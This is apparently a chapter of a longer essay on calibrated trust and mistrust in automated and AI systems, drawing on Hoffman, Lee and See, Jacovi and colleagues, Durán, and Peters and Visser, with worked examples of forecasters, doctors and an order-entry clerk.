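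Hoffman's later idea of *negative trust* is the certainty that any machine will eventually fail. He separates it from mistrust, which concerns a particular tool in a particular task or situation, so the same person can have negative trust and still trust the radar program tonight. The wording in his papers is not entirely consistent, since *Metrics for Explainable AI* uses "negative trusting" for a broader category that includes mistrust. The distinction is still useful, because without it one would have to conclude that expert forecasters mistrust every instrument they use.

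In Hoffman's account, the forecasters never simply trust their tools, but look for evidence that the tools are wrong. Ines would do this if, before issuing her July warning, she looked for a gauge under the storm that showed hardly any rain. If she found none, her trust in the estimate would have survived a check that could have undermined it. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had such evidence when his lookouts reported white water ahead, but he did not act on it.

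A one-word answer to an interviewer is weak evidence of how forecasters behave. People who say they never trust their technology may check it carefully, or they may be tired of it and use it much as everyone else does. Negative trust seems most valuable when it leads to checks that could change the forecaster's mind in either direction. A forecaster who looks only for reasons to reject the program will end up like Karl.

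### How trust changes with use

Hoffman prefers the verb "trusting" to the noun "trust" because he regards trusting as something people keep doing. According to the 2009 essay, trust can be stable for a while, but users have to maintain and manage it. They can also maintain mistrust, which the essay calls unfortunate.

Unjustified mistrust can last because trust and reliance affect each other. People tend to keep their reliance fixed while their trust changes, then change their reliance abruptly when trust crosses some threshold. Sometimes they can see how well a machine performs only while relying on it. Hoffman and colleagues say both effects can undermine calibration.

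Suppose Karl's trust in the program falls a little with each bad winter estimate. He keeps using it as before until one day he stops for good. If its makers correct the error with melting snow the following year, he won't find out, because he no longer sees any estimates. Evidence can still correct misplaced trust, because someone who keeps using a program sees its results and has a chance of noticing the bad ones.

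In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues describe a path that one user might take. The user is cautious or sceptical at first, and a good explanation leads them to justified trust. Later the system, perhaps a neural network that classifies images, makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user swiftly becomes sceptical of all its classifications, which is unjustified mistrust. After receiving further explanations and exploring how the system performs, the user reaches appropriate trust and reliance.

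They offer this as one of many possible paths and do not claim to have observed it in real users. It is plausible, but the third step mixes justified and unjustified mistrust. If a network labels a photograph of a dog as a teapot, the user has learnt that it does not recognise dogs in the way people do. It is reasonable to trust the network somewhat less after that, and the loss of trust may reasonably extend to photographs of cats. The user's mistake is to doubt *all* the classifications equally, including kinds that the network has handled correctly thousands of times. Muir and Moray's operators were more discriminating when a pump's bad display made them doubt its controls but not the rest of the plant.

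Recovering trust is the least certain step. The same paper warns that trust in machines can be hard to re-establish once lost. The 2009 essay is more optimistic. It says that explaining why automation gives false alarms can reduce the effect of those errors on trust. It also suggests that repaired trust could be stronger than trust that never broke down, though it draws this from research on apology and forgiveness in online transactions. A user who forgives a machine may trust it more without knowing any better when it will fail. The path ends in *justified* trust only if the second round of explanations teaches the user which images the network gets wrong.

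The path ends in a region, so Hoffman can say that users converge even though their trust never settles at one value. Within the region, a user's trust may still rise for one image and fall for the next. New kinds of images or an updated network can cause the user to leave the region.

### Active exploration for trusting

If trust has to keep changing, users need ways to find out when it should change. In active exploration for trusting, users test the reasons for trusting a machine and look for its limits, instead of waiting for its failures to surprise them. Hoffman and colleagues say this exploration should aim to maintain "an appropriate and context-dependent expectation" of the system. They list what it involves, and each item raises a question for designers.

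Users should be able to verify their reasons for taking the machine's output as true. The designers of the radar program would have to decide what a forecaster can check an estimate against, and whether she has time to do so. For example, the display could put the nearest gauge readings beside each estimate. Users should also be able to assess how uncertain the situation is. The program could show this by giving a range of 10 to 45 millimetres instead of a single figure of 40.

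Another item concerns recommendations that users should not follow even though they *appear* trustworthy. The January estimate looks just like the July one, with the same colours and number of digits. The program could mark the height at which snow is melting, so that forecasters can see when the beam is passing through it. Hoffman and colleagues want users to discover such indicators for themselves and understand what they mean, especially for use under time pressure or with too much or too little information. An indicator should also help users see when they can trust the program. If the mark is absent in July, Karl has a reason to stop ignoring the program.

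Users should also be able to recognise and correct their own unjustified trust and mistrust. This may be the hardest item to design for, because unjustified trust feels the same as justified trust to the person who has it. Designers could let forecasters record what they expect before they see the gauge readings, then show them where they tend to go wrong. Ruth might learn from this that she is too trusting about distant rain.

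The last item on the list is that users should anticipate when not to trust a system that has no fault. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a system in good working order may even call for extra caution. The radar program isn't broken in January. It applies its usual formula to an echo that the formula doesn't suit, so a fault alarm would have nothing to detect. The Royal Majesty's autopilot likewise did what its makers had programmed it to do. A user who thinks of trust as confidence that a machine won't break down will miss such failures, because they come from the limits of the design.

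Users have to meet difficult cases to learn those limits. Hoffman and colleagues think that appropriate trust emerges especially from cases at the boundary of the competence envelope, the range of tasks and conditions in which the system performs well. *Measures for explainable AI* adds that exploring the envelope means experiencing how, when and why the AI fails. Ordinary work may provide too little of that experience. If a serious error occurs in one storm out of 50 and a forecaster works through 20 storms in her first year, she has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no such error that year. She would learn faster from a collection of past storms that included the program's worst failures. But if the collection consisted mainly of failures, she might expect them too often, so the designers would also have to tell her how rare they are.

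Exploration also takes time, and its benefit depends on what is at stake. Few people would study the limits of a program that recommends films. The effort seems worthwhile for a program that warns of floods, but the forecaster needs to explore it on a quiet day, before a storm forces her to decide in three minutes. Designers can provide the archive and the indicators, but managers have to set aside time for her to use them.

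The journal version leaves out the list and the user's path, but Hoffman still holds the idea behind them. His *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024), which appeared in print in July 2026, criticises attempts to list the factors that influence trust and to "design in" trust. He proposes treating trusting as an emergent, something that arises as people work with a machine, rather than as an attitude. The fourfold distinction does not require going that far, because Ruth's mistrust on a January night can be an attitude that emerged from years of checking rain gauges.

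## What makes trust justified

In the weather office, Ines and Ruth were right about the radar program and had good reasons for their views, while Tom and Karl were wrong and had poor reasons. But people can be right for poor reasons or wrong despite good ones, and in those cases it is unclear what Hoffman means by "justified".

Writers on trust use "justified", and its near-synonym "warranted", in at least three ways. They may call trust justified when it matches the system's trustworthiness (*fit*), when the person has adequate evidence for it (*grounds*), or when the system's trustworthiness produces it, so that the trust would change if the system became better or worse (*causation*).

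The philosopher Philip Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, distinguishes two standards for trust. One person's trust in another should match how reliable the other is. In some contexts the person should also have good reasons for trusting, since trust without them would be reckless. Nickel thinks this matters especially for professionals, who have an obligation to act reasonably when they trust others. A doctor who risks her patients' health on a guess acts wrongly even if the guess is right and they all recover.

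### Three doctors and their skin programs

Suppose that three doctors use different programs to classify photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious.

Nadia's program is reliable, but she has never looked into how well it performs. She trusts it because the screen looks professional.

Omar's program did very well in a careful audit in which independent dermatologists compared its answers with biopsy results. He read the audit before he began to trust the program. Last week the maker installed an update that makes the program miss many early melanomas. Nobody has told Omar, and the screen looks the same as before.

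Petra's program has always been bad. She mistrusts it only because she dislikes all computers, and she would mistrust an excellent program just as much.

| Attitude | Fit | Grounds | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia trusts a good program for its looks | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Omar trusts a degraded program because of an audit | Not justified | Justified | Not justified since the update |
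| Petra mistrusts a bad program because she dislikes computers | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |

Fit and grounds give different answers for all three doctors. Causation gives the same answer as grounds for Nadia and Petra, but the two can also differ when the user is right. Suppose a fourth doctor reads an excellent audit of another program, which the publisher has mistakenly filed under the name of his own program, and his program happens to be just as good. His trust fits and he had every reason to believe the audit, but his program's quality did not contribute to his trust.

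Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, compare trust of this kind to Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases, in which someone has a true belief and good reasons for it but is right only by luck. They think such trust has little practical interest. Yet they also mention public trust based on a company's reputation, and trust like that seems common enough to matter. The reputation may be good evidence, even though the trust would survive a decline in the product.

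### Lucky guesses and blameless errors

The main objection to the fit reading is that it counts trust as justified even when it is a lucky guess. Nadia will trust the next polished program too. If she uses ten of them over the years and six are reliable, her trust will fit only those six, and she won't know which ones they are.

A defender of fit can reply that Nadia's trust already fails to fit when more than one program is considered. It is equally high for good and bad programs, so it lacks what Lee and See call resolution. Checking fit across enough systems and conditions would reveal almost any bad way of deciding what to trust. But her employer has only one program and sees that her trust in it is correct, and so would have no warning that she will trust the practice's next program just as much, even if it is bad.

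The grounds reading has the opposite problem, because Omar is justified under it even though his patients go home with undiagnosed melanomas. If the point of justified trust is to prevent harm, this looks like the wrong standard.

One reply is that a standard for people can only require them to respond well to evidence they have or could reasonably get. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, philosophers connect appropriate trust with epistemic responsibility, meaning that people are responsible for using suitable methods to weigh evidence. Omar used suitable methods, and the fault lies with the maker. Anyone who calls his trust unjustified should be able to say what he should have done differently.

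However, the audit covered only one version of the program, and software changes over time. Omar could have checked the version number or kept comparing some of the program's answers with biopsies. A stricter grounds reading would require him to have some reason to think the audit still applied. But no doctor can repeat an audit every day, and some silent failures will get past every reasonable check.

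The Royal Majesty's officers are harder to excuse, because the evidence against their trust was on the screen in front of them.

### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the most detailed version of the causation reading. They start from trust between people, where one person believes another will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. Following Hoffman, they describe trust in AI as an attempt to anticipate the effects of a system's behaviour under risk. A loan officer trusts an AI credit score only if she understands that the score could be wrong and would mind if the borrower defaulted. If she is sure of the answer, she can agree with the system without trusting it.

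The user anticipates that the system will keep a *contract*, meaning a specified behaviour. Two possible contracts are "the program finds 95 percent of melanomas" and "the program works equally well on dark and light skin". A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should state the contract, since a system may keep one and break another. They suggest the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, privacy and non-discrimination, as a source of useful contracts.

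Even trust that a system is "correct" needs a more exact contract. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two programs that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half of the time. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often about some kinds of case than others. Suppose the second program is right about 90 percent of loan applicants with long credit histories and 10 percent of those with short ones, and that the two groups are equally large. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can follow the program's advice for long histories and do the opposite for short ones. She will then be right 90 percent of the time, although the program is still right only half of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, rather than on its general performance.

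Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a contract *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. (Ferrario and Loi point out that philosophers often use "warrant" differently, for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.) Nadia's case is based on an example from Jacovi and colleagues. A large budget tends to pay for both a good model and a good interface, so a polished screen is some evidence of a good model, and on the grounds reading Nadia might deserve a little credit for noticing it. But if engineers ruined the model and left the screen alone, she would trust the program as before. Jacovi and colleagues accept that such trust is unwarranted even if the program never fails her.

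Warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning, and such trust is called *intrinsic*. A patient may trust a doctor in this way because she supports her claims with respectable studies. An AI system gains intrinsic trust only if the user understands how it actually reaches its decisions and this matches the user's own idea of how it should. A dermatologist, for example, expects a program to examine the edge and colour of a mole. Someone who does not know how to diagnose a mole gains no intrinsic trust from seeing the program's reasoning, however simple it is.

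The source of trust is *extrinsic* when it is the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for years. Users can learn about an AI system's behaviour from an expert's opinion, its record in use or tests, but they are then trusting the evaluation. For that trust to be justified, the evaluation has to use cases like those the user will meet, conditions must not change much, and the measure has to reflect whether the system fulfils the contract. Omar's audit may have met all these requirements when the auditors wrote it, but it misled him because it evaluated a version of the program that he no longer uses.

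### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by its cause, so they can propose an experiment to detect it. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, then make it worse or better, or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If Nadia rates her trust at 80 out of 100 and still gives 80 after a month with a degraded program, none of her trust was warranted, whereas if a colleague's rating falls from 80 to 30, much of his trust was warranted.

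The result for Omar depends on when the researchers change the program. If it had been worse before the audit, the auditors would have noticed and Omar would have trusted it less. When it became worse after the audit, his trust stayed the same. Jacovi and colleagues' definition requires only that it be "theoretically possible" to affect trust by altering the system, and doesn't specify when the alteration happens. The later change matters more to Omar's patients because they depend on the present version.

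Ferrario and Loi raise the more serious objection that a causal link does not justify any particular level of trust. A doctor's trust might fall from 95 to 90 while her program's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 55. She passes the test to some extent because the program's decline affected her trust, but she now trusts the program far too much. As worded, the test would even pass someone whose trust fell whenever the program improved. Ferrario and Loi also describe a doctor who stops checking a system's results because a new feature displays statistics about the system's training data. They call his trust warranted but not justified, because a real feature of the system caused it but gave him no good reason to stop checking.

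The best reply is to make causation one requirement among several, as Ferrario and Loi do. Their ideal is trust that is both justified and warranted. One could also combine causation with fit, requiring that trust be at the right level and remain so as the system changes. This is close to Lee and See's calibration with high temporal specificity, but causation also covers changes that never happen. A program may stay equally good for ten years, and a user's trust may match it throughout, without anyone learning whether she would have noticed a decline.

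### Trusting a system that nobody can survey

On the grounds reading, someone has to decide what evidence is adequate for a system whose workings nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) take up this question for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't have access to, and can't survey, all the steps of its justification. A simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If people had to check every step before believing a result, their belief would hardly ever be justified.

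Durán and Formanek's answer is *computational reliabilism*, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People are justified in believing a computer's result if it comes from a reliable algorithm, one that gives true results most of the time. They can find signs of reliability without looking inside the algorithm. Durán and Formanek name four sources: verification and validation, which check that a program computes correctly and that its results match the world; robustness tests; the history of successful and unsuccessful uses; and expert knowledge.

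In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He compares an algorithm to a microscope, whose reliability depends on the laws of optics, the user's knowledge and a scientific community that can accept or reject what the user reports. The case of BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, illustrates the community's role. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) recount that other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and that the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate improved the evidence for and against the result, and researchers could take part without inspecting the algorithm.

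Durán holds that reliability is a tendency to give true results, including in cases that have not yet come up, and so is more than a track record. He illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán treats as about 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had apparently learnt some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

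Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output justifies believing that someone is a criminal. Researchers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and facial features alone are no reason to call someone a criminal. He is surely right, but his conclusion fits poorly with his definition, since an algorithm that is right 95 percent of the time seems reliable. Durán and Pozzi write that the same network can count as reliable because of its accuracy, but that people cannot trust its outputs.

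In terms of the contracts that Jacovi and colleagues describe, a good record supports trust only in the contract it covers. The network may fulfil the contract of telling Wu and Zhang's two sets of photographs apart, but that is hardly evidence that it will identify criminals in the street, which nobody tested.

In practice, computational reliabilism mostly supports the grounds reading, though it can sound like the fit reading because its definition mentions only whether the algorithm is reliable. As Ferrario and Loi observe, Durán and Formanek don't recommend relying on untested reliability. They want tests and other signs of it, which are evidence. A strict reliabilist would say that Nadia is justified in believing that a particular mole is harmless, whatever she thinks of the program, because a reliable program produced the answer. But her belief that the program is good would not be justified,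 because she formed it by looking at the screen, which is a poor way to judge programs.

### Whether a track record is enough

Durán and Pozzi discuss two difficulties for the theory. A medical system may agree with oncologists in nearly every case and then tell one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The system is still reliable by definition, but it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it as before. Also, nobody is likely to have all the relevant signs of reliability, so people may give too much weight to the few they have.

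A good record can also be less informative than it looks. A program that is wrong in 1 percent of cases still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. And if its few errors all concern one kind of melanoma, its high overall accuracy will not reveal that weakness.

Requiring an explanation does not remove the need for testing. Durán and Pozzi point out that explanations often come from a second program that describes the first and may itself be biased or mistaken. A third program could check the second, but it would need checking too. Eventually, people have to rely on something they have tested but do not fully understand.

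An opaque system can therefore earn justified trust, but hardly on its track record alone. The user also needs some reason to think that her next case is like those in the record, with the same version of the system, similar patients and the same contract. She might get this from a log of updates, regular comparisons with biopsies or a trial on local patients, none of which requires her to understand the network.

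### What explanations can add

Ferrario and Loi ask when an explanation can contribute to trust that is justified and warranted. They regard trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring. *Simple* trust is reliance without monitoring and without any beliefs about trustworthiness. *Reflective* trust is just the belief that the system is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic* trust combines that belief with low monitoring.

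A doctor who has learnt a program's error patterns, and for that reason rarely checks its answers, has paradigmatic trust that is justified and warranted. A more careful colleague who also believes that the program does what it promises, but checks most of its answers, has only reflective trust.

On this account, explanations foster trust only if they help justify the user's belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either. Explaining a program to its user does not make it more accurate. They think an opaque program that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one tested on a few. Developers may use explanations to find errors, but then the test results of the improved program, not the explanations, justify trust. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether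 an answer is right is monitoring the program, which by their definition means trusting it less.

They see a better role for explanations when a patient trusts a doctor and a program together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a program that is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. An explanation highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the program. These are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, they make the doctor and program together more reliable. The public can then trust medical AI because it can count on doctors not to rely completely on the program.

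Much of this argument depends on defining trust as the absence of monitoring. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. But if trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold, a doctor can trust a program and still check it.

The argument also works better for explanations of single answers than for general ones. If a doctor learns that her program's training data included no scarred skin, she has a reason to check it more on scarred skin and perhaps less elsewhere. Separate test results for scarred skin would serve her just as well, as Ferrario and Loi could reply, but somebody has to think of running that test, and an explanation may suggest it. The dermatologist's case raises a different doubt, because it assumes that he interprets the highlighted image correctly. Ferrario and Loi present their argument as a priori and say that researchers still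 need to measure how reliable doctors and programs are together.

### Eight cases in medicine

Medical ethicists have classified trust in medical AI by whether the system deserves trust, whether a person trusts or distrusts it, and whether the person's reason is good or bad. This gives eight cases. Trust or distrust is well placed in only two of them, where it matches what the system deserves and rests on a good reason. The table gives an example of each case.

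| Attitude | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a good system | It has passed proper tests (**well placed**) | It is convenient to use |
| Trust in a bad system | Its advice matched the guidelines this time | Its maker advertises aggressively |
| Distrust of a good system | Its advice broke the guidelines this time | Prejudice against the head of the company |
| Distrust of a bad system | It learnt only from patients unlike this one (**well placed**) | Dislike of all computers |

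A patient who trusts a good system because it is convenient may get the same treatment as one who trusts it after looking at the tests. The taxonomy still classifies the first patient's trust as misplaced, because someone who trusts without scrutiny is likely to trust dangerous systems too.

The columns are rather coarse. Omar and a patient who saw the system agree with the guidelines once both count as trusting a bad system for a good reason. But Omar had a thorough audit, while the patient had a single case, which is relevant evidence but far too little. The row on distrust of a good system also does not separate distrust of one recommendation from distrust of the rest. A doctor who rejects one piece of advice because it breaks the guidelines may well be right about that advice. She goes wrong only if she then distrusts everything else the system recommends.

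### Which reading suits Hoffman

Hoffman's writings support both grounds and fit as standards for justified trust. On grounds, he speaks of evidence that gives adequate warrant for trust, and he wants users to be able to verify their reasons for taking a machine's output as true. He also counts the novice's belief that computers are infallible as unjustified, even if the novice's own computer is good. On fit, he wants trust to match the machine's competence envelope, the range of conditions in which it performs well.

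The causal definition of warranted trust has less direct support. It is Jacovi and colleagues' own, although they borrow from Hoffman the idea that trust anticipates behaviour under risk. Still, users who keep exploring a machine's limits, as Hoffman recommends, would probably notice if it became worse and trust it less, so their trust would meet this definition.

Hoffman seems to require both fit and grounds for justified trust. In his example, a user doubts all of an image classifier's answers after one strange mistake. This doubt has neither, since it doesn't match what the classifier can do and one mistake is poor evidence for it. Nadia and Omar each lack only one. On this reading, his scheme puts them together under unjustified trust, although they need different help.

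Omar needs to hear about the update, and his trust should then fall. Nadia needs to see how her program performed in tests. The results would justify her trust without changing its level, so a researcher who measured only that level would conclude that the information had no effect.

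## Why justified mistrust is a good outcome

A good explanation will sometimes lower a user's trust. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues write that appropriateness "refers to the fact that mistrust, as well as trust, can be justified". They mention this in passing while discussing how well people and AI systems work together, and don't argue for it there, but one can build an argument from the rest of the paper.

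A system's competence varies with the task and the situation, so its users have to decide, often case by case, whether to rely on it. An explanation should help them decide. If an explanation leads a user to trust the system less where it is weak, and she stops relying on it there, it has helped her as much as one that leads her to rely on the system where it is strong.

The most debatable step in the argument is the claim about what explanations are for. Hoffman and colleagues' own list of users' goals includes the satisfaction of understanding a system, and a rejected loan applicant may want an explanation to contest the decision. So the argument covers only people who have to decide whether to act on a system's output, including the forecasters, doctors and ship's officers discussed so far.

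*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) reports that many studies assume explanations increase trust, but the results are mixed, with some showing an increase, some no effect and some a decrease. One possible reason is that explanations reveal problems users would otherwise have missed, in which case a fall in trust may mean that the explanation worked.

### When a check is worth its cost

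Suppose a wholesaler uses a program to read handwritten order forms and enter the quantities. It gets 97 percent of the forms right. Marta, a clerk, can check an entry against the form in one minute, and she always notices an error when she checks. If she doesn't check an entry that is wrong, the wrong goods go out and she spends 50 minutes fixing the mistake.

A form that she doesn't check costs her 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 minutes on average, and a form that she checks costs her 1 minute, so she should check. In general, checking pays when

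p × L > c,

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of a check. For Marta, checking pays whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. A program that is right 97 percent of the time sounds trustworthy, but it isn't good enough for her to use unchecked.

The answer changes with the stakes as well as with the program. The table keeps the cost of a check at one minute.

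| Loss from a missed error | Checking pays above | Program right 97% of the time | Program right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | Accept | Accept |
| 50 minutes | 2% | Check | Accept |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.1% | Check | Check |

*And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter on modelling trust, separates the trust a person has in a situation from the trust she needs in it. Marta's opinion of the program may be exactly right and never change, but she would need far more trust to leave it unchecked if she moved to a hospital pharmacy where the same program read prescriptions.

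Marta trusts the program to read most forms but mistrusts it as a substitute for looking at them herself. She expects it to be right 97 times in 100 and checks it only because errors are expensive. Checking alone doesn't show mistrust, since someone could do it merely because her employer requires it. But Lee and See define trust as an attitude about whether a system will help achieve one's goals, and Marta doubts that unchecked entries will help her send out orders without costly mistakes.

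Now suppose the developers add a display that marks the forms on which a digit was hard for the program to read. Out of 1,000 forms, it marks 200, which contain 26 of the program's 30 errors. The program is therefore wrong on 13 percent of the marked forms and only 0.5 percent of the others.

| What Marta does with 1,000 forms | Checks | Missed errors | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every entry | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |
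| Checks a random half | 500 | 15 | 1,250 |
| Checks every entry | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks the marked forms | 200 | 4 | 400 |

The display helps Marta whether she used to accept every entry and now mistrusts the marked forms, or used to check every entry and now trusts the rest. A general warning that the program makes mistakes might lead her to check a random half, which would save much less time. A glowing account of how well the program works could persuade her to trust it more and stop checking altogether, and she would then lose 500 more minutes than if she had kept checking everything.

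### Mistrust of a system that has no fault

The radar program deserved mistrust in melting snow even though it had no fault. Hoffman and colleagues cite David Woods of Ohio State University, a co-author of the 2009 essay about computer security, for the general point that a system can deserve mistrust without being faulty. They add that users may need such mistrust "perhaps especially" when a system is working as it should but the context varies in ways nobody foresaw.

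A customer who wants two dozen boxes might write "2 doz." on the form. The program's makers designed it to read digits, so it enters 2. The 2 is clear, so the display doesn't mark the form. The program has worked exactly as its makers intended, but the customer will get 2 boxes instead of 24.

The word "especially" makes sense because some failures are harder for the user to see than others. A broken program may crash or enter absurd quantities, and either would put Marta on her guard. When a working program is given an unsuitable form, it produces an entry that looks ordinary, and Marta has less reason to check it the better the program usually works.

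In research on automated driving, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) likewise distinguishes system malfunctions from system *limitations*. A car reaches a limitation when the road or the conditions change to ones its makers did not design the system for, and it then signals the driver to take over. The driver doesn't have to know every limitation as long as the car can detect when it has reached one. The order program cannot detect that "doz." matters, so Marta has to know that it reads only digits. She could learn that from an explanation of how the program works, before the first wrong delivery.

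### Distrust, mistrust and undertrust

Papers use different names for Marta's doubt about the marked forms. Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, so it is always an error. Marta's low trust in the marked forms matches the program's poor performance on them, so Lee and See would call it calibrated. Hoffman would call it justified mistrust. In the weather office, Karl wrongly ignored a good summer estimate and Ruth rightly doubted a bad winter one. Hoffman would say that both mistrust the program, but Lee and See would say that only Karl distrusts it.

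A 2009 essay by Hoffman, Lee and colleagues uses the phrase "justified versus unjustified distrust" but has "mistrust" in one of its laws. Peters and Visser treat the two words as synonyms. Some computer scientists who model trust add a third term, *untrust*, for the space between trusting and distrusting. This term fits Marta's view of the program as a whole, which is favourable but not enough for her to stop checking.

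| Term | Who uses it this way | Meaning | Can it be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Lee and See | Trust below what the system can do | No |
| Mistrust | Hoffman and colleagues | Doubt about a system in a given task or situation | Yes |
| Distrust | Peters and Visser | Wariness that can exist alongside trust | Yes |
| Untrust | Some computer scientists | A state between trust and distrust | Yes |

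The first row needs its own term, and *undertrust* is the obvious choice because it means that trust is too low. *Mistrust* can then name the attitude without implying that it is right or wrong. A display that reduces distrust corrects an error by definition, but one that reduces mistrust may remove doubts that users need. A researcher who reads about the two results in separate papers may think that the displays did equally well.

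### One scale or two

The last two columns of that table don't show how mistrust is related to trust. Trust and mistrust could be opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one always means less of the other, or they could be two separate dimensions, so that a person could be high or low on both.

Peters and Visser favour treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. They argue that more trust helps people who rely on a system too little, but doubt that less trust is the remedy for people who rely on it too much, because those people would then rely on it less even where it is right. People who rely on it too much need to be able to find reasons *not* to rely on a particular output. Peters and Visser connect this ability with distrust, and recommend a "healthy" amount of distrust alongside trust. A user with healthy distrust examines the system's outputs critically but is still willing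 to use the system.

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), writing about trust at work, define trust as expecting beneficial actions and distrust as expecting harmful ones. A clerk who expects neither help nor harm from a program on her first day using it has little of either. After a year, she may trust it to save her hours and also expect it to make some expensive mistakes, so that her trust and distrust are both high. Lewicki and colleagues describe people in this position as pursuing opportunities while watching for risks.

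Peters and Visser also collect psychological studies in which distrust proved useful. In one study, suspicion made people more creative. In others, people the experimenters led to distrust remembered more than those led to trust, and in one of these the trusting group accepted more misinformation. A proposed explanation is that trust draws attention to similarities and distrust to differences. Noticing differences would help someone comparing a form with a screen. But these studies didn't test people supervising AI systems, so they show only that such a benefit is possible.

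The most direct evidence comes from the questionnaire that researchers on trust in AI use most, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. People who agreed with the trust statements tended strongly to disagree with the distrust statements, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve.

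Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested that conclusion in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). In an online experiment, 1,485 participants observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire. The researchers then examined which answers varied together. A model with a single factor, meaning one underlying attitude behind all twelve answers, fitted poorly. Only a model with two factors, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted acceptably. Peters and Visser report that Spain and colleagues had also found evidence for two factors when they tested the questionnaire on automation.

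An average over all twelve answers can therefore hide a real difference. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One user averages 4 on both the trust and distrust statements, and another averages 5 on trust and 5.4 on distrust. After the usual reversal of the distrust answers, both users have an overall average of exactly 4. The first may have no strong opinion, while the second may rely on the system a good deal and watch it closely.

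Still, the result is weaker evidence than it seems that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. The distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones, and people may answer negatively worded statements differently whatever the subject. That alone could produce a second factor. Two factors can also be closely related, so finding them does not show that many people score high on both trust and distrust. Finally, Scharowski and colleagues adopt a definition of trust that requires a person to have something to lose, but the participants only watched the interactions.

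They also cite brain-imaging research that links trust with regions involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with regions involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. If distrust is that sort of feeling, it poorly describes Marta checking a smudged 7. She could do that calmly, and Hoffman's mistrust requires only that she doubt the program on smudged forms.

Whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions is probably still an open question. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of studies on users' trust, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) accept the two dimensions but admit that few researchers have tested them and that much of the work repeats common-sense assumptions. Peters and Visser mention an idea for a better test, taken from a study of online banking customers, of whether distrust predicts how closely people monitor a system. If two clerks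 trusted the order program equally and the more distrustful one checked it more, a single scale would miss the difference between them.

The case for justified mistrust does not depend on the answer. The display lowered Marta's trust in some kinds of form and raised it in others, and a single scale can describe this if each kind has its own place on it. She benefits from being able to tell the kinds apart, which Lee and See call resolution. Peters and Visser are right that lowering her trust in every entry would help her little, as the row for a random half shows.

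Treating trust and mistrust as two dimensions would matter more to someone who judges an explanation by a questionnaire. Peters and Visser imagine a method that helps people spot a chatbot's invented facts. Users might trust the chatbot less because they see its errors. They might trust it as much as before but be warier, or trust it more because they can verify what it tells them. A researcher who measured only trust could not tell from any of these results whether the method had worked.

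### The price of vigilance

Mistrust takes time and attention. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision when people cannot practically observe everything themselves, so someone who mistrusts a system has to supervise it again, and may do it badly. If Marta gets tired and notices only 60 percent of errors, a check saves her 0.03 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.9 minutes on average but takes 1 minute, so checking every form is no longer worthwhile. She should still check the marked forms, because each of those checks saves 3.9 minutes.

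Mistrust can deprive people of the benefits of a good system, as it may have done in the paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. This is a strong objection to unjustified mistrust, but not to mistrust confined to the cases a system handles badly, because people lose nothing of value when they reject a wrong answer.

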